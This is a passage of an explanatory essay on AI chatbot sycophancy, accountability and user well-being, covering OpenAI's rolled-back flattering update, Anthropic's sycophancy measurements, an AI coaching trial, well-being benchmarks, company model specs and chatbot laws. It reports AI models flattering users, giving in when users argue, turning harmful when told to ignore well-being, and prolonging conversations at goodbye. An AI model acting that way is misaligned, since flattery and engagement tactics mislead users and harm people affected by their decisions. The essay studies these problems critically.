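OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when users' ratings were good. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

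This supports the second step of the critics' case, because training on approval seems to have made the model less likely to disagree. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

The episode also suggests that people don't simply want flattery. The small trial went well, but the full release led to a public backlash within days. People may enjoy one flattering reply and still object when they notice that the model flatters everyone. Cheng and colleagues' participants each met a single adviser, so they couldn't notice such a pattern.

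### Sycophancy in 2026

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and at least one company reports progress since then. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, what they should do. An automatic grader labeled 9% of them sycophantic. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

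Sycophancy was twice as common when users argued with Claude's answer (18%) as when they didn't (9%), and they argued most often about relationships. This finding goes further than the third step of the critics' case, that users don't restore limits, because some users removed a limit by talking Claude out of disagreeing with them.

Anthropic used these patterns to create practice conversations for training newer models. It then had the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The improvement extended to other subjects, but Anthropic can't say how much the practice conversations contributed, because many things change between versions. In June, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat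 about "wet blanket" responses, suggesting that a model can also be too discouraging.

These figures are a company's measurements of its own products, and the company used one of its models to do the grading for the 9% figure. They also can't be compared with the 51% from the Reddit posts, because readers had blamed the author in all of those posts. Comparing companies is also difficult, because Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual objections and the least sycophantic on one that tests for social flattery.

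### Friends who can refuse

The friends who pretend to admire Nozick's artist would never withhold their approval, so it carries no information. Suppose that a user thinks there is a 50% chance she was right to cancel her sister's visit. She asks an adviser who approves of 90% of right actions and a share *x* of wrong ones. If the adviser approves, the chance that she was right becomes:

P(right | approval) = 0.9 / (0.9 + *x*)

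With a frank friend who approves of only 10% of wrong actions, the chance rises to 90%. With a chatbot that approves of 51% of them, the models' average on the Reddit posts, it rises to 64%. If the adviser approves of wrong actions as often as right ones, the chance stays at 50% and she learns nothing from the approval, though it probably makes her feel better.

Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that people trust good mentors and trained therapists because they are willing to say unwelcome things. A good mentor doesn't praise every idea, and a trained therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells.

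Better training could give a chatbot that kind of frankness, but a friend's refusal does more than tell her she is wrong. Her sister can decline to visit again until she apologizes, and can forgive her if she does. A chatbot has lost nothing through her behavior, so it has nothing to forgive. A less flattering chatbot would therefore be a better adviser and could encourage her to go back to her sister, but she would not be accountable to it.

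Defenders of chatbots can reply that some people have no sister or friend to go back to. Some people told Claude that they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Others have friends but are too ashamed to tell them about a gambling debt or a relapse. Without a chatbot that listens and doesn't judge, they may not tell anyone. Friends can also be wrong or cruel, and someone whose whole family sides with an abusive husband needs an adviser who doesn't take his side.

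This is a good argument for patience and warmth but a weaker one for flattery. Anderson and colleagues distinguish supporting a person from endorsing what she believes or plans. A chatbot can tell her that it makes sense to be hurt without telling her that she was right to read her husband's messages. In the imagined conflicts, critical replies left people about as willing to make amends whether the tone was friendly or machine-like, so kindness doesn't seem to make criticism less effective.

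Flattery may also do the most harm to people who have nobody else to turn to, since they have no friend to correct it. It's hard to say how many users are in that position. Only 22% of the people in Anthropic's sample mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but many others may have done so without mentioning it.

### An AI coach and the feeling of being answerable

Chatbots can also make people feel more accountable. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 20 minutes with Leon, an AI coach that ran on a Claude model. Leon asked about their work, what energized them and what mattered most, then helped them word their goals. A second group answered written questions on the same subjects,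 and a third just typed in their goals.

Two weeks later, 323 people who had passed the attention checks rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The coach's group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34 and the group without support 3.02. The coach did significantly better than no support (*d* = 0.33), but not significantly better than the questionnaire (*d* = 0.08). Much of the benefit may therefore come from thinking about one's goals for 20 minutes, which people can do without AI.

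The coach differed most clearly from the questionnaire in how accountable people felt. Just after setting their goals, people rated statements such as whether the goal-setting system would hold them accountable for achieving the goal. The coach's group scored higher than the questionnaire group (*d* = 0.43) and the group without support (*d* = 0.68). But the reported differences imply that the coach's group averaged about 4 out of 7, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical person felt only moderately accountable to the coach.

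A mediation analysis, the method that Chi and colleagues used for ownership, suggests that feeling accountable added about 0.15 points of progress compared with the questionnaire. This effect is small, and the estimate is valid only if feeling accountable caused the progress. For example, conscientious people might both feel more accountable and get more done.

Two other features of the trial limit the comparison with the questionnaire. First, people reported their own progress. Second, 53 people dropped out of the questionnaire group at the first session, probably because the app made them spend at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire. Those who stayed may have been unusually determined, which would make the questionnaire look better than it is.

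The trial still counts against a simple version of the critics' case, in which AI always weakens accountability and users always prefer it that way. The coach made people feel more answerable than the questionnaire did, and right after the session they were also more willing to recommend it (*d* = 0.52). The result differs from that of Chi and colleagues, whose participants did less to pursue goals that an AI had written for them. Leon asked questions and let people decide, so much so that 40% of the goals in its group had nothing to do with careers.

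But feeling accountable to Leon doesn't make a user accountable to anyone. If she ignores her goals, Leon can ask what happened, but she hasn't let anyone down and can close the app without consequences. The feeling might fade once she realizes this, and two weeks is too short to tell. The trial also didn't compare Leon with a human coach, which would have been useful.

Feeling accountable for one's own goals also differs from feeling accountable to someone one has hurt. The same chatbot could keep a user working towards a promotion while assuring her that she owes her sister no apology. A company could also increase engagement by making her feel that she has let her coach down whenever she skips a session. She would then score higher on a questionnaire about felt accountability, even if she was no closer to her goals.

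## Proposals for what AI systems should preserve

A coach like Leon can make people feel accountable without helping them much, so its maker needs a better training target than that feeling. Anderson and colleagues argue that the target should be how users' lives go afterwards. They want providers of large language models to offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on, and they could keep the ordinary model for tasks such as coding or summarizing, where they can judge the result immediately.

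### Training for well-being

In the new mode, the user would pick a role for the chatbot. A concierge would do what she asks, a collaborator would think a problem through with her, and a coach would challenge her. When the chatbot objected, it would give a short reason based on her goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it. It would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and point them out. This would preserve some of a good friend's frankness, but the chatbot couldn't stay away until she apologized, as a friend could.

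Providers would test whether the mode works by asking volunteers how they are doing days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement (being absorbed in an activity, not using an app), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They would also measure outcomes specific to the problem, such as whether the user regrets a decision.

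Some training signals would take few resources. For example, a provider could reward single replies that invite the user to see the other person's side, once psychologists had confirmed that such replies lead to good outcomes. Using a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out would take more resources. Comparing whole conversations and favoring those that people later regretted less would take the most.

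Those predictions help with what engineers call credit assignment. If a user reports three weeks later that a conversation about her sister helped, it isn't obvious which reply deserves the credit. One solution is to reward each reply for how much it changed the prediction:

reward for reply *t* = *V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

*V*(*t*) is the predicted follow-up score just before reply *t*, and the final *V* is the score she actually gives. Suppose the predictions before three replies are 5, 6 and 4, and she later reports a 7. The chatbot earns +1, −2 and +3 for the replies. The total is 2, which is her score minus the first prediction, so the chatbot can earn more overall only by raising the score she reports. Anderson and colleagues point out that techniques like this divide credit among the replies but can't establish that the score is the right goal.

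One weakness of the score is that it is slow and noisy. If the new mode raised life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need roughly 6,400 people in each group (16/0.05²) to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could find that many people, but it would wait weeks for each result, whereas engagement figures arrive the same day.

Self-reports also depend on who replies. If a chatbot helps 60 users, who would each report a 7, and harms 40, who would each report a 3, the true average is 5.4. But if half of the first group answers the survey and only a tenth of the second does, the company sees an average of 6.5.

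Even "less regret" can be gamed. A chatbot can reduce a user's regret by assuring her that she was right to shout at her sister, and a survey of users would miss any harm to her sister. Anderson and colleagues would therefore set separate limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and harm to others, but these limits help only as far as the company can measure those things.

They haven't tested the mode. They cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI and ended up no better off, but the study supports their diagnosis rather than their remedy. Their best reply to the measurement problems is that companies already optimize for retention and similar proxies, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits.

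### Scoring models on flourishing

Benchmarks are faster than studying users' lives because they grade only a model's answers. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo released in 2025, has 1,229 questions in seven areas, including close relationships, character, and meaning and purpose. It combines the area scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes a low score in any one area. A model that scored 80 in six areas and 30 in the seventh would get about 70, while an ordinary average would give it 73. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100, and meaning and purpose was among the weaker areas.

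HumaneBench, also from 2025, tested 15 models on 800 realistic scenarios, first with their usual settings, then with instructions to prioritize users' well-being, and then with instructions to disregard it. About two-thirds of the models became actively harmful when told to disregard well-being. This matters because the company that builds an app usually writes the model's instructions.

Both sets of results cover models that companies have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. A high score also shows only that a model gives answers the graders approve of. Neither benchmark measures how using a model affects people over time, such as whether they see more of their friends over a month.

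### Limits built into the product

Designers can also add limits without settling what flourishing is. Utz (2026), in *Environmental Slow AI*, proposes five principles for generative systems:

- **Restraint**: not using AI should be a real option.
- **Sufficiency**: the output should be no larger than the task needs.
- **Selectivity over retention**: the system deletes outputs unless the user chooses to keep them.
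- **Material visibility**: the user can see roughly how much energy or water a request takes.
- **Friction as affordance**: some pauses and confirmations are useful because they give people time to think.

Utz wants to protect the environment rather than meaning, but most of the principles would give users back decisions that today's products make for them. Midjourney, an image generator, returns four pictures per request by default, and some heavy users of such tools have reported making 2,000 to 5,000 images a week, too many for most people to care much about each one.

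Utz also sketches a way to measure restraint. Testers would collect requests that an ordinary tool handles equally well, such as arithmetic a calculator could do. A system's "restraint rate" would be the share of these requests where it declines, points to the other tool or recommends doing without AI. Neither the measure nor the principles have been tested with users.

The table applies expiry and three other limits from earlier cases to the story app.

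| Limit | What it would preserve | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping points | The reader's chance to decide whether to go on | The next chapter waits until she asks for it, and a goodbye gets a short goodbye | People who received a plain farewell left within seconds; breaks made television more enjoyable |
| Fixed story facts | Consequences | The program records who has died, and the model can't change the record | Bicking's account of a game without them; no test with players |
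| A first draft by the user | Effort and authorship | She writes the turning point, and the AI suggests changes | People did less about goals that an AI wrote; nobody has tested drafting first |
| Outputs that expire | Scarcity and selection | Chapters disappear after a week unless she saves them | None from users |

On authorship, the Centre for Future Generations' *The "Five Cs"* distinguishes generating ideas from selecting among them, and argues that only generating builds ability. It cites an experiment in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but the stories as a group more alike. A reader who picks the best of four endings is selecting, so by this argument a menu of options would not build ability the way writing a first draft does. But many people use story apps to read, and making them write would spoil the experience.

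Letting old content expire conflicts with keeping a story's facts fixed unless the designer treats the two separately. If the app deleted an old chapter and, with it, the record that a character had died, the character could come back. The app should therefore let spare drafts expire but keep the facts. Conversations with an adviser are harder to handle, because a user who was badly advised may need the transcript to complain.

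Fixed facts and stopping points seem like the safest of these limits to try first, because readers who don't care about them lose little and the problems they address have appeared in real products.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, which in principle covers the user's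 sister.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's new Spec criticizing a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The same passage warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". Under the Spec, GPT may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

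OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) addressed engagement more directly. It set the goal of optimizing for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That is a good goal, but somebody has to decide which time is beneficial, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model showed that this can't be judged by the length of a visit.

Under the Spec, GPT should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and should not become a substitute for relationships, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). If a user has said that she wants to learn a skill and then asks GPT to do the work, it should briefly explain the trade-off without lecturing her, and let her choose between handing over the task and working on it together. OpenAI has also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, according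 to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

One example in the Spec concerns limits that users set for themselves. A user who once asked GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that ordering it straight away and flatly refusing both count as violations. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or she would like to wait a little before deciding. The story app could do the same for a reader who banned resurrections in chapter one and wants one in chapter nine.

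Sometimes another person sets the limit. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer has told an AI math tutor to give only hints, and a student tells it to ignore that instruction and solve the problem. The *Model Spec* says the tutor should keep giving hints. This limit is stronger than the cake rule because the student can't lift it when she is tired, but it is also less her own.

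These rules have gaps. The provisions on agency are defaults, and users and developers can change most defaults, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). A company building a companion app on GPT might therefore be able to weaken the agency provisions. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The cake example may be one of these, since asking takes little effort.

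Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they do us good, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable under the constitution if the user would endorse it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping the person find support elsewhere.

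In practice, the two documents would often lead to the same reply. Anthropic's standard is easier to state, but "on reflection" is hard to apply to a user who hasn't reflected. Both companies can rewrite their rules at any time, and OpenAI has published eight versions of the Model Spec since May 2024.

OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. The version of ChatGPT it launched in August 2026 for ages 13 to 17 is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Parents can block access during Quiet Hours, and a teenager or parent can choose Study Hours, when the chatbot guides students toward answers instead of supplying them. Elgan argues that OpenAI is knowingly leaving harmful features switched on for adults. A fairer conclusion is that the company could offer adults the same controls and let them decide, and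 that its main drawback would be lower usage.

### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot act, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

| Duty under SB 243 | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Say clearly that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | All users |
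| Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services | All users |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users |
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI, and remind the user at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break | Users the operator knows are minors |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the user to engage in sexual conduct | Users the operator knows are minors |
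| Report each year on crisis referrals and protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Operators, from July 1, 2027 |

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Unlike the companies' own rules, this makes the operator accountable to the people it harms.

The act does much less about engagement. An early draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause. The break reminder remains, but it appears only after three hours. Sensor Tower estimated TikTok use at 90 minutes a day, so a typical user of an app used that much would never see the reminder. An operator could also comply with every duty in the table while its chatbot tried to prolong the conversation each time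 a user said goodbye.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the critics' concern. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that keeps someone 80 seconds longer by discouraging them from leaving probably doesn't cause significant harm, although it might if this happened every evening for months.

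Measures from 2026 focus on young people. The European Commission's November proposal on loot boxes, which is not yet law, would protect under-18s, and Meta's August settlement with 48 US states mostly concerns children and teenagers. Legislators find it easier to limit what companies do to children because few people object to paternalism toward children.

### Whose idea of a good life?

An adult who wants another chapter at midnight can reasonably object to a software company interfering. The company may also misjudge her, since she might be a nurse who works nights and has the next day off. Anderson and colleagues reply that people would choose the well-being mode, see its reasons and be free to overrule it. They concede that some paternalism remains because defaults and labels still steer people. But existing products steer people too. When an app starts the next chapter automatically,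 the company behind it has made a decision for the reader in its own interest.

With an opt-in mode, by contrast, the people who would benefit most may never switch it on. In Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment, most students preferred the version that left people less satisfied. A provider could ask every new user to choose a mode, with neither one preselected, and ask again after they have tried each for a month.

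Limits that people set for themselves largely avoid the charge of paternalism, but they need to hold when people are tempted to break them. Suppose the reader has decided to stop after one chapter a night, and has a 10% chance of giving in each night. Her chance of keeping to the limit for 30 nights is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If any loosening of the limit took effect only the next morning, and this delay cut the nightly chance of giving in to 1%, her chance of lasting the month would be 74%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small delay could matter more than a stern warning. She should still be able to tighten a limit or close her account immediately, so that the delay never benefits the company.

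People also disagree about what flourishing is. The Flourishing AI Benchmark includes faith and spirituality among its seven areas, which will seem essential to some users and irrelevant to others. Anderson and colleagues suggest balancing several goals openly rather than committing to one philosophy, but someone still has to choose the weights. Narrower targets are easier to agree on. For example, a Buddhist and an atheist can both want an app that lets them stop when they said they would. But a narrow target leaves out much of what makes a life go well.

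Competition is a more practical difficulty, because a user whose chatbot tells her she owes her sister an apology may move to one that tells her she was right. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to the flattering adviser. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when an assistant was too flattering and again when it became cold. But restraint isn't always bad for business. In Chai's tests, the label that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Where restraint drives users away, the law can set a minimum standard for all companies, as SB 243 does for operators that serve Californians.

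Finally, companies can turn limits into new ways of holding attention. Utz worries that firms will adopt the vocabulary of Slow AI without the substance. Expiring chapters could easily be misused in this way. A notice saying "Your story disappears tonight" would bring many readers back, and the app could then charge for storage. The test from Diablo III applies here because the provider would gain from the reader's fear of losing something. A company could keep the benefits of expiry without exploiting that fear by sending no reminders, selling no extensions and letting the reader save a chapter with one tap as she finishes it. It could also publish how expiry affected return visits, so that outsiders could check whether the limit reduced or increased use.
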